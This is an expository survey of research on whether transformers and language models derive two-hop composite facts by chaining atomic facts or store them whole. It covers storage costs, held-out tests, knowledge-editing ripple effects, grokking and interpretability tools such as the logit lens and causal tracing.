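# Composing Learned Relations or Memorising Their Composites

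## Deriving a composite fact or storing it

Relational composition means chaining two known relations to reach a fact that neither gives alone. Someone who knows that Ana's mother is Bea, and that Bea was born in Lima, can work out where Ana's mother was born without ever having been told. They might instead have learned "Ana's mother was born in Lima" as a separate fact, and could then give the same answer without knowing that her mother is Bea. Psychologists study whether people derive or recall the answer in a given case, and machine-learning researchers study the same question in neural networks, including the language models behind current chatbots.

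A relation maps one entity to another. For example, *mother of* maps Ana to Bea, and *birthplace of* maps Bea to Lima. An atomic fact consists of an entity, a relation and the entity it leads to. A composite fact, such as that Ana's mother was born in Lima, follows from chaining two or more atomic facts. Bea, the entity in the middle of this chain, is the bridge entity. The question "Where was Ana's mother born?" describes the bridge entity without naming it, and it is called a two-hop question because answering it takes two lookups, or hops.

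Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write each relation as a function, which makes the structure plain:

mother(Ana) = Bea
birthplace(Bea) = Lima
birthplace(mother(Ana)) = Lima

The output of the inner function becomes the input of the outer one. The combined function, birthplace ∘ mother, is a composite relation, and it applies to anyone who has a mother. The notation requires each relation to have one answer, so Yang and colleagues use only facts whose answer is unique or the best known. A learner that derives composites needs a table of mothers and a table of birthplaces. A learner that stores them also has a table that maps each person directly to their mother's birthplace, such as Ana to Lima, and each entry in it is a stored composite.

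### Learning a composed relation as a new list

The problem typically arises when a model learns a base relation and then trains on a relation composed from it. The model eventually answers every training item correctly, but it may only have memorised the new pairs alongside the old ones.

Qiao and Li (2022), in *Learning and Compositionality*, study a very small case. Their learner is a probabilistic program made of symbols joined by weighted links. Some symbols hold a table of inputs and outputs, and others chain two existing symbols together. The learner was first trained on short strings of digits and learned f(x) = x + 1, with 9 wrapping round to 0. Qiao and Li then trained it on g(x) = x + 2, which is f applied twice. Although chaining symbols were available, the learner filled a new table for g. A table covers only the digits included in training, so a learner trained on g for 0 to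 6 fails on 7, 8 and 9.

The result persisted through two changes to the experiment. In the first version the table for g replaced the one for f, so Qiao and Li wrote strings in which f's output had to appear before g's. The learner then kept both, as two separate tables. When they built f in from the start, the learner still failed to compose in all ten runs. They attribute this to the search, which has to guess f by chance for both slots to find "f, then f". The odds of that shrink with the square of the number of symbols. The learner composed only when they weighted the starting odds towards that pair. Neural networks search differently, so this explanation does not directly apply to them, though the same outcome occurs there.

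Accuracy on trained composites cannot show whether a model derives a composite fact or has stored it. Suppose training contains "Ana's mother was born in Lima" and ninety-nine statements like it. A learner that chains the underlying facts scores 100 out of 100, and so does one that has memorised the hundred statements. Training reduces a number called the loss, which depends only on the model's answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the loss therefore does not distinguish memorising from reasoning. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) report a network that passed 99% on its training facts, both atomic and composite, when its best score on unseen composites was 9.2%.

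### How a language model holds and chains facts

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A network's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training from scratch starts from random parameters, so experimenters can write all the facts themselves and know exactly which ones the network has been trained on. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already been trained on a large body of text. Experimenters often use it to add facts about invented people, since these cannot have appeared in the earlier training text.

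A transformer runs each of its layers once, in a fixed order. To answer the question about Ana's mother in one pass, the model has to identify Bea in one layer and look up her birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in layer 10 but the model identifies Bea only in layer 20, layer 10 has already run. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) write in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* that the network cannot "go back" and apply the same lookup again, so it may need a second copy of the fact in a later layer.

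Writing down the middle step avoids this problem. A chain of thought is text that a model produces on the way to its answer, such as "Ana's mother is Bea, and Bea was born in Lima." Once the name Bea is in the text, the model processes it as new input, starting from the first layer. A latent answer is one the model gives without writing out any steps. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented couples and their birthplaces, then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. When the models worked step by step, they could name the spouse, Hay, and then the fictional city. When told to answer directly, they scored at chance level.

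*Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a test whose prompt contains three birth years, three statements each linking two people who share a birth year, and a question that requires combining them. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and none of the models trained for the study reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters.

That test supplies its facts in the prompt, and released models can do far better on such material. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, all three scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts from their parameters, they scored only 37 to 64% on two-hop chains, although they knew every fact involved. The choice between deriving and storing a composite fact concerns this harder case.

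### Three checks

Three checks can help distinguish a derived answer from a stored one, though none is conclusive alone. Researchers can ask the model for a composite fact that was left out of training, change an atomic fact and see whether the composite answer changes to match, or look for the bridge entity in the model's internal computation.

If training includes the facts that Dina's mother is Eva and that Eva was born in Quito but never combines them, a list of memorised composites has no entry for the birthplace of Dina's mother. A right answer therefore suggests chaining, but how strongly depends on what else training contained. Zhang and Chen (2026), who use the same mother-and-birthplace example in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, describe a solution between a list and a general rule, in which the second hop works only for people who served as a bridge somewhere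 in training. This solution answers the question about Dina correctly if Eva was the bridge in another training sentence, but fails if Eva appeared only in atomic facts. Zhang and Chen measure general composition only with questions whose bridge appeared only in atomic facts. A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut that skips the chain. For example, if Dina's name is common in Quito, then Quito is a good guess whoever her mother is.

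If Bea's birthplace is revised from Lima to Cusco, a learner that derives the composite will give Cusco as the birthplace of Ana's mother. A learner that stored the composite will still give Lima, because the revision did not change the stored fact. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *MQuAKE*. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister, the answer to who is married to the British Prime Minister should also change. Models edited with the methods they tested could recall the edited facts but failed badly on questions that depended on them.

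The dependent answers may have failed to update because of how the edit was made, rather than because they were stored. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that fine-tuned models repeated a new fact 97 to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions in which the new fact was the first step. Shi then inserted the model's own internal representation of the new entity at the point in the question that describes the bridge. On one model, this raised scores from between 21 and 28% to about 55%, with nothing else changed. So the second hop still worked, but fine-tuning had put the new fact in a form that the second hop could not use.

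Which fact changes also matters. In Shi's tests, plain fine-tuning got 81 to 89% of questions right when the edited fact was the last step of the chain. The correct answer in those cases is the word the model has just learned to produce, so getting it right is weaker evidence of chaining. Moving Bea to Cusco is an easier test of this kind. Giving Ana a different mother is harder, because the answer is then an old fact about somebody else. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes both cases with the musician Prince. If Prince is given a new sibling, the profession of Prince's sibling should change, and here the new fact comes first in the chain. The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should also change, and here the new fact comes last.

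The remaining check is to look for Bea inside the model. Each layer of a transformer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and researchers can calculate from that list which words score highest. Yang and colleagues gave models the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and measured how highly the name Stevie Wonder scored at the words that describe him. A model that had stored the composite fact would not need to represent him there. But representing him does not prove that the model used him to reach the answer, so they also strengthened that representation and checked whether the answer moved towards the one the model gives when the prompt names him outright.

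Failing to find the bridge is no more conclusive than finding it. Johnston and colleagues could not recover the bridge from networks whose results on unseen questions were consistent with two-step composition. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether language models split such a question into hops or store the composed relation as a single unit. On some four-hop questions, they could read out the final answer at an earlier layer than the first bridge.

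### Composites with a name of their own

The wording of "Ana's mother's birthplace" shows which relations to chain and in what order. Many composites have names that don't show this. "Maternal grandmother" refers to the same woman as "mother's mother", but a learner that meets the first term must also discover the rule that defines it.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) defines a composite rule as a name for a path. For example, "grandfather" names the path father, father. One name may cover several paths, and *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) defines "grandmother" as the mother of one's father or mother. The same work criticises an old test set of 112 family facts about 24 people for supplying "aunt" and "uncle" as plain labels. A model can fit those facts without learning that one's mother's sister is an aunt.

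Storing the composite is not obviously a mistake. Until a learner has evidence that a maternal grandmother is a mother's mother, "maternal grandmother" is a relation like any other, and the evidence supports only a list of facts about it. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) formalises this in small artificial worlds where every entity is a point in space and every relation is a fixed displacement. A relation z always leads to the same entity as x followed by y, so z = x + y as vectors, but the network has to learn this from the facts. In one experiment, the training facts for z connected different pairs of entities from those connected by x followed by y. This is like knowing the maternal grandmothers of some people and the mothers' mothers of others, but never both for the same person. The network can then fit every fact and still have the rule wrong, and further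 training on the same facts does not correct it.

Rydel next added a single z fact joining the two ends of a known path. After 2,000 passes through the data, the networks retrieved between 77 and 100% of the withheld z facts, depending on their depth. Matched networks without the extra fact stayed between 3 and 11%. These networks are very simple, so the logic carries over to larger models more than the figures do.

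The phrasing of the training text also matters. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, fine-tuned four language models on family facts involving about 512 renamed people, then tested them on withheld relationships that follow from the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. One version of the text named everyone ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and the other left out the middle person ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). Models trained on the version without the middle person got 73% of the withheld relationships right. Models trained on the version that named everyone averaged 1% across this rule and a similar one about inverses.

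Their explanation, worked out for a simplified linear model, starts from the fact that "Dana's parent" and "Ines" must both lead to Vera. When the text omits Ines, this encourages the network to represent the description and the person in the same way, and the rule then follows. When the text names her, the network can get each step right separately, so it is no longer pushed to represent the two alike.

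### Why it matters which one a model does

A stored list takes more room, because the number of composites grows much faster than the number of atomic facts behind them. It also fails on new combinations of known parts, a problem long debated under the heading of systematic generalisation. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models had to state the birthday of a person's friend. They rarely managed this for people in the held-out group, even when they correctly named the friend and gave the friend's birthday.

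Storing composites also makes corrections harder. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses "ripple effects" for the further updates that one changed fact implies. In a model that derives its composites, editing the base fact can produce those updates too. Yang and colleagues conclude that editing base facts will never be enough in a model that recalls complex facts whole. Someone correcting Bea's birthplace in such a model must also find and correct Ana's mother's birthplace, and every other stored fact that depends on where Bea was born.

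## What storing and deriving cost, and which new questions each can answer

Johnston and colleagues quantify the extra storage that composites need. They compare three algorithms that a network could use to answer two-hop questions, and calculate how much storage each needs and which unseen questions it could answer.

### Three algorithms

Suppose Ana's mother is Bea and Bea's boss is Carl, and the question is who Ana's mother's boss is. Written as functions, the algorithms are:

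Table of answers: h(Ana, mother, boss) = Carl
Two copies: f₂(f₁(Ana, mother), boss) = Carl
One copy, used twice: f(f(Ana, mother), boss) = Carl

The table h has one entry, a stored composite, for each combination of a person and two relations.

With two copies, f₁ and f₂ both hold atomic facts. The lookup in f₁ gives Bea, and f₂, in later layers of the network, takes Bea as input and gives her boss. Using one copy twice works the same way, but both lookups use a single store of facts. This is like looking up Ana in an address book, reading Bea's name there, and turning to Bea's page.

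An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass, so it cannot return to an earlier layer to look up something else. Johnston and colleagues therefore believe that a network cannot reuse a single stored copy without some form of recurrence, meaning a way to run the same parameters again on their own output. Chain of thought is one such form.

### The storage each one needs

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten bits can single out one person among 1,024, so a fact whose answer is one of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits. If each of the 1,000 people has 10 relations, such as mother, boss and best friend, there are 10,000 atomic facts. One copy of them takes 100,000 bits, and two copies take 200,000. The table of composites needs an entry for each combination of person, first relation and second relation, which makes 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 entries and 1,000,000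 bits.

For N people and R relations, one copy takes N·R·log₂N bits and two copies take twice that. The table takes N·R²·log₂N bits, which is R times as much as one copy.

Converting bits to parameters requires knowing how many bits each parameter stores. In a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across networks of many sizes and shapes.

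| Algorithm | Bits, two-hop questions | Parameters at 2 bits each | Bits, three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, reused | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| One copy per hop | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Table of answers | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 10,000,000 |

The 2-bit rate requires clean data and a lot of repetition. The networks reached it when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw each fact 100 times. With seven parts of useless text to one part of useful text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. A model trained on web pages probably stores rarer facts much less efficiently.

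Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, estimated the same quantity by searching for the smallest network that could memorise a set of random facts without error. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, the networks held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. They also cite an estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models, so the conversion between bits and parameters is uncertain by a factor of nearly two. This uncertainty does not affect the ratios between the algorithms.

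Looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers more than once, do not have a higher rate. However, *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that looping preserves or improves multi-hop reasoning, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looped models learn multi-hop questions from fewer examples.

### Longer chains

The last column of the table extends the count to three hops. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any k, a transformer with k layers can answer k-hop questions in one pass if every layer contains a lookup of all the atomic facts. Their construction extends the two-copy algorithm to k copies.

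They also construct an alternative that stores the answers in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each name as it enters the network. Each person's embedding holds the answers to every k-hop question about that person, and the layers only select the right one. With 10 relations, that is 100 answers per person for two hops and 10,000 for four. This takes as much storage as the table of answers, with the entries grouped by person.

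Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a network must always answer correctly in one pass and its embeddings are small, it has to store the facts in the weights of its layers. To keep those weights small, the embeddings must grow exponentially with the number of hops. For embeddings of intermediate size, the researchers suspect the true requirement is higher than their bound. Chain of thought avoids this trade-off because the network answers a series of one-hop questions. Each embedding then needs only that person's own facts, and a single layer is enough for a chain of any length.

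Their small experiment gives this limited support. They trained one-layer networks on 2,048 people with up to 16 relations and four hops. With chain of thought, accuracy was near perfect throughout, as long as the embeddings were trainable. Without chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased. But a one-layer network has no additional layers to hold a copy for each hop, so the drop shows the limits of the embedding solution without testing the layered one.

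### When training contains only some of the composites

A real training set rarely includes every possible composite. The composite-to-atomic ratio, φ, is the number of composite facts in the training data per atomic fact. A network that memorises everything it sees therefore stores (1+φ) times as many facts as there are atomic facts. Wang and colleagues point out that a network that derives composites needs one copy of the atomic facts, plus a second copy of those that appear as a second hop. Its storage is at most twice the atomic facts, however many composites training includes.

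In one experiment, 2,000 entities had 20 relations each. About 38,000 atomic facts yielded 342,000 training composites, a ratio (φ) of 9. Storing all the facts and composites takes 380,000 entries, while deriving the composites from the facts takes at most 76,000.

When φ is small, the advantage can vanish. If Bea is one person's mother and nobody else's boss, aunt or friend, the second copy of "Bea's boss is Carl" helps answer only one question, and storing that question's answer would take just as much space. If she is also the aunt of four people, the same copy helps answer five questions, which would need five entries in a table. The saving therefore comes from composites that share a second hop, which are more common when φ is larger.

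*The Cost of Compression* (2026) expresses the saving as a limit on errors. In its model, each base fact determines the answers to a block of questions. A learner that exploits this uses its limited memory only for the base facts, so it has fewer independent facts to store, however many questions each one answers.

These counts describe how much a network must store to use a given algorithm, not which algorithm it will learn. In the example with 1,000 people, a network with a million parameters has room for any of the three, including the table with the atomic facts beside it, and the loss is the same for all of them. A shortage of room doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the compact solution either. Wang and colleagues found that their networks memorised first and began to compose only after far more training, a delay known as grokking.

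Basareh and colleagues found that whether derivable facts need a smaller network than random ones can depend on how well the experimenter tunes the training. One of their datasets has three relations, the third of which always equals the first followed by the second. This composite relation has its own token (a unit of text the network reads), so it resembles "maternal grandmother" more than "mother's mother". One third of the facts therefore follow from the other two thirds. After a thorough search over training settings, this dataset fit in a narrower network than the same number of random facts did, at every size from 360 facts upwards. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured data needed just as wide a network as the random data. Every composite was in the training set, so the experiment did not test whether the networks could answer new ones.

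### Which held-out questions each algorithm can answer

The algorithms also differ in which questions they can answer without having seen them. Suppose the test question is again "Who is Ana's mother's boss?" The fact "Ana's mother is Bea" is also the first hop in "Who is Ana's mother's sister?" If Bea is Dan's aunt, the fact "Bea's boss is Carl" is also the second hop in "Who is Dan's aunt's boss?" For this example, Johnston and colleagues' predictions are as follows.

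| What training contained | Table of answers | Two copies | One copy, used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test question itself | Right | Right | Right |
| Only other questions, with Ana's mother as a first hop and Bea's boss as a second hop | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Ana's mother as a first hop, but Bea's boss only as an atomic fact | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Bea's boss as a second hop, but Ana's mother only as an atomic fact | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
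| Both facts only as atomic facts | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| One of the two facts nowhere at all | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Almost every held-out test of composition relies on some part of this table. An in-distribution (ID) test uses unseen composites whose atomic facts did appear in other compositions, as in the second row. A network that passes must be doing more than looking up memorised answers. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses composites whose atomic facts appeared only on their own, as in the fifth row. Only a network that can apply one store of facts in either position should pass. A network that passes the ID test but fails the OOD test behaves as if it had a separate copy of the facts for each position.

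The predictions assume that the network has learned the chaining procedure perfectly and lacks only facts. A network may also derive some composites by chaining and store others, which gives scores between the extremes. A shortcut can also produce right answers in any row, including the last. So the table is most useful for ruling out algorithms.

### Johnston and colleagues' experiment

To find out which algorithm networks learn, Johnston and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 profiles of invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, chosen at random, so "child" was not the reverse of "parent". Each also had 4 properties (birth city, birth date, employer and university), which could come only at the end of a chain. The networks had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters and were trained on ten two-hop questions for every one-hop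 question.

Every atomic fact was in training as a one-hop question. The experimenters held out two-hop questions in seven ways. Four sets held out all two-hop questions with a particular first person, first relation, bridge entity or final attribute. Two more held out particular pairs, either a first person with a relation or a bridge entity with an attribute. The seventh was an in-distribution test, made up of complete questions whose parts all appeared in other two-hop questions.

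Measuring storage was harder than for simple facts, because the number of bits a network must hold depends on the algorithm it uses. Johnston and colleagues calculated the stored information under each algorithm and checked which result agreed with the rate of about 2 bits per parameter. The two-copy calculation fitted best. As the networks grew, their measured content rose almost to the 2-bit line, then levelled off because there were no more facts to learn. The smallest networks were far below the line, having learned little more than to guess.

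They acknowledge that the fit has weak points, since their own networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-hop questions and the test assumes both a rate and an algorithm. With 17 relations, a table of all the answers would be 17 times the size of the atomic facts, so an error of this size hardly matters when distinguishing a table from two copies of the facts. It matters more when distinguishing two copies from one, which differ only by a factor of two.

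The held-out questions support the same conclusion more directly. Networks that answered without writing out steps succeeded on the complete questions and failed on the other six sets. In Wang and colleagues' account, the early layers hold all the atomic facts, while the later layers lack those that never appeared as a second hop. A network like that should handle a first hop it has seen only as an atomic fact. Their OOD questions could not test this, because both facts in each question had appeared only on their own. Johnston and colleagues tested the two positions separately, and their networks failed in both.

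Chain of thought changed the storage result. When the networks wrote out the bridge entity before the answer, their measured content was too high for two copies of each fact and close to the rate expected for one, so they seemed to learn each fact only once. That should have let them answer all seven sets, but it did not. They always succeeded with held-out pairs of bridge entity and attribute and never with held-out first people. On the other sets, some training runs succeeded and others failed, with no clear pattern. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned not to write certain names in positions where those names never appeared in training, and that this habit competed with the rule.

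### Networks trapped in memorising

Small networks stored the composites instead when Johnston and colleagues cut the number of relations from 17 to 4 and kept ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. These networks learned hardly any one-hop answers. Their storage matched that of a table of independent answers, and they failed on every held-out set, including the complete questions that the other networks had managed.

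Their explanation depends on how often each question recurs. With 4 relations, there are four times as many distinct two-hop questions as one-hop questions. Two-hop questions make up ten times as much of the training, so each one comes up 10/4 = 2.5 times as often as each one-hop question. With 17 relations the figure is 10/17, or about 0.6, so each one-hop question comes up more often than each two-hop question. In the 4-relation case, memorising a two-hop answer reduces the loss more than memorising an atomic fact, so the network memorises two-hop answers first and fills its limited capacity with them. To learn the atomic facts, which it needs for chaining, it would have to give up some of those answers, and the loss would rise before it fell. Johnston and colleagues describe these networks, which had enough parameters to do substantially better by composing, as "trapped".

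This explanation is a hypothesis about training that they did not test separately. Still, the experiment is a clear case of a network using the algorithm that needs more storage when it was short of space, which no one would expect from the storage count alone.

Looking inside the networks did not help to tell the two groups apart. The experimenters trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the bridge entity from a network's internal numbers. A probe with no information would have a loss of 6.47, and lower is better. In the largest network, which composed well, the best probe at the position of the relation word had a loss of 3.81 for the bridge entity and 3.82 for an arbitrary relative of the first person, so the bridge hardly stood out. In two networks of about 890,000 parameters each, probes recovered the bridge better from the one that memorised than from the one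 that appeared to compose, although the memorising network also had fewer relations to distinguish.

### Rules and facts in one budget

The counts so far leave out the capacity the network uses for the chaining rule. That is reasonable when a question spells out both relations, since one general procedure covers every case. When a composite relation has its own name, the network also has to store which relations the name stands for, so each new name takes up more capacity. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, count this storage and the facts against the same capacity.

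They start from the total information that a trained model retains about its training set, and prove that it divides into three parts:

I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z)

I(X; Y) is how much knowing X reveals about Y, and whatever follows a vertical bar is already known. W is the model, S the training set, Θ the rules, B the atomic facts, Z all the true facts (atomic and composite), and K the selection of those facts used for training.

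The term with Θ is rule learning, which covers rules such as that a maternal grandmother is a mother's mother. The term with B is atomic-fact memory, which covers facts that no rule can supply, such as that Ana's mother is Bea. The term with K is excess memorisation, or information about which true facts were in the training set. If a model can name Ana's maternal grandmother, a fact stated in training, but not Dina's, which it could have worked out, its answers also reveal which of the two facts was in the training set.

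These terms measure information, whereas Johnston and colleagues count storage space. A second copy of the atomic facts takes up parameters but adds no information. The content of a stored composite also adds no information if the model has the rule and the atomic facts. A real network may therefore need considerably more storage space than this decomposition implies.

Xu and colleagues then ask how well a model with a fixed budget can reject false claims. Let C be the budget, n₁ the number of atomic facts, and β the share of false atomic claims that the model accepts as true. If the model accepts every true atomic fact, and true facts are rare among the possible claims, then

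C_rule + C_gen + n₁ · log(1/β) ≤ C

C_rule is the least information needed to learn the rules. C_gen is the least excess memorisation implied by the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data. To accept only one in 100 false claims, a model needs at least 6.6 bits per atomic fact, and to accept only one in 1,000 it needs about 10. The capacity it uses for rules is no longer available for rejecting false claims, so a model can learn every rule and still accept more false atomic claims.

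In their experiments, each fact is a sequence of three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. A rule says that relation a followed by relation b equals composite relation c, which has its own token that does not indicate a or b. The facts form clusters, each around a central entity that acts as the bridge. A centre with 64 incoming and 64 outgoing relations has 128 atomic facts, which yield 4,096 composites, each under a different rule. Other centres have different entities but share the rules, so a network can learn a rule at one centre and apply it at another.

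Xu and colleagues trained the networks on all the atomic facts and a varying share of the composites. For some centres, they trained on half the composites and tested on the other half, which is an in-distribution (ID) test. Other centres had no composites in training, but they did not test these centres, so the experiment has no out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

To measure β, the researchers found the lowest probability that a network gave to any true fact, atomic or composite, and counted the wrong answers to atomic questions that received at least that probability. They compared networks from 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters. Small and medium-sized networks generally had the fewest false positives when training contained a moderate share of composites, and did worse with very few or very many. Larger networks were less sensitive to the mixture. With 1,024 rules, the larger networks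 had both few false positives and near-perfect accuracy on unseen composites over a wider range of mixtures.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks on 16, 256 or 6,400 rules, holding the numbers of atomic and composite training facts fixed. Networks learning 6,400 rules generally produced more false positives than networks of the same size learning 16 or 256, and the difference was smaller in larger networks. They take this as qualitative support for the shared budget, but say they did not measure the three information terms directly.

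Errors may increase with the number of rules because the rules compete for space, and also because each rule has fewer training examples. With equal numbers of atomic and composite training facts, 16 rules get about 1,500 examples each, while 6,400 rules get about four, which may be too few for the networks to learn some of them. The way errors are counted would amplify this effect, because a single true composite with a low probability lowers the threshold for every atomic question. Part of the benefit of larger networks may come from their depth. The two smallest had one layer and the largest had six, and extra layers give a network somewhere to perform a second lookup after the first.

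## Networks trained from scratch on facts and their compositions

Most current work on when networks derive composites and when they store them builds on an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and some of their compositions, and continued training long after the networks had fitted all of this data. They then examined the networks' internal states to see how the networks reached their answers.

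### The invented facts

The facts form a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, chosen at random, and each leads to another random entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. The facts have no pattern, so knowing Ana's boss gives no clue about her mother, and a network can learn them only by storing them.

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 95% of the 40,000 atomic facts to an in-distribution (ID) set and the other 5% to an out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The training data contained all the atomic facts and a random selection of the composites that chain two ID facts. The ID test used other composites of two ID facts, and the OOD test used composites of two OOD facts.

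An ID fact leads to an entity that has, on average, 19 ID facts of its own, so the graph contains about 722,000 composites of two ID facts. The composite-to-atomic ratio, φ, can therefore be at most about 19. The main run used φ = 7.2, or about 274,000 training composites, 38% of those possible. Every composite has one second hop, so φ is also the average number of training composites in which an ID fact is the second hop. At φ = 7.2, a fact like "Bea's boss is Carl" would be the second hop in about seven training composites.

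The networks had eight layers and the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each entity and each relation was a single token. For an atomic fact, the network read "Ana, mother" and had to produce "Bea". For a composite, it read "Ana, mother, birthplace" and had to produce "Lima". Only the final answer counted towards the loss. Training used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

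Eight layers of this size contain about 57 million parameters. At φ = 9, a list of every atomic and composite fact in training would take up only about 2 million of them, at 2 bits per parameter, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the networks learned to compose.

### Generalising long after fitting the training data

In the main run, accuracy on the training facts passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the parameters. Until then, accuracy on the ID test had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and ID accuracy continued to rise until it was almost perfect, after about 50 times as many steps as the network had needed to fit the training data. OOD accuracy stayed at zero, with no sign of change even when they extended the run to 2 million steps.

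Such delayed generalisation is called grokking, after *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which described it in very small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. One network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 numbers. It got nearly every training entry right in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. Unlike a network that has worked out modular division, which needs no table, a network that has worked out composition still needs the 40,000 atomic facts.

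The length of the delay depends strongly on φ. At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7% on the ID test before it had finished fitting the training data. The training set then contained about 95% of all possible ID composites, leaving few to generalise to. The number of steps needed to fit the training data varied much less, staying under 25,000 at every ratio. Power and colleagues similarly found that, in arithmetic, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time when training covered more of the table.

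Raising φ also adds training examples, so the amount of data might have caused the speed-up. To test this, Wang and colleagues fixed φ at 9 and varied the number of entities. The gap between fitting the training composites and generalising to new ones hardly changed when measured in passes through the training data, and OOD accuracy remained zero. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same.

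### Why a network abandons a list that works

Wang and colleagues adopt the explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that produces answers. Varma and colleagues suppose that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both fit the training data, and that the network learns the memorising one faster. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its loss by giving the right answers higher scores. This requires larger parameters, while weight decay shrinks them. The circuit that produces higher scores with parameters of the same size therefore strengthens relative to the other, and if that is the generalising circuit, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has stopped changing.

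Varma and colleagues argue that each additional training example makes the memorising circuit less efficient but doesn't affect the generalising one, so a network will generalise above a critical amount of data. To test this, they took a network that had already generalised and trained it further on a set below the critical size. As predicted, it went back to memorising. Another network, trained on close to the critical amount of data, levelled off at 83% test accuracy.

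Wang and colleagues accept the efficiency argument but propose a critical distribution instead of a critical amount of data, because in their runs more data at a fixed φ made no difference. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Varma and colleagues assume that a generalising circuit handles a new example without storing anything more, which is true of a new composite but not of a new atomic fact. Adding an entity to the random graph brings 20 new atomic facts, which a network must store whether it composes or memorises, so both solutions grow at the same rate. Adding composites about existing entities makes only the memorised list grow quickly, for the reasons given in the storage count.

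The effect of weight decay fits this account. At φ = 9, networks generalised sooner with stronger weight decay. But weight decay cannot be the only pressure towards the compact solution, because Power and colleagues' million-step run on modular division generalised without it. Wang and colleagues also point to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, which may favour simpler solutions by itself.

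### Two tools for looking inside

Test scores show that the network changed, but not how. To find out, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing, which both work on hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer passes on for one token, so a question of three tokens has three hidden states at every layer. The hidden state for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

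At the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score becomes the answer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), with examples from GPT-2. When the model had read "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess completed the last word as "autoreceptor", and later layers corrected it to "autoregressive". Nostalgebraist warns that the lens reveals only some of the information in a hidden state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

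Causal tracing can show whether the rest of the network uses the information found in a hidden state, which the logit lens cannot do even where it works. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then added random noise to the name so that the model was less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value to see which ones made the right answer more likely again. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

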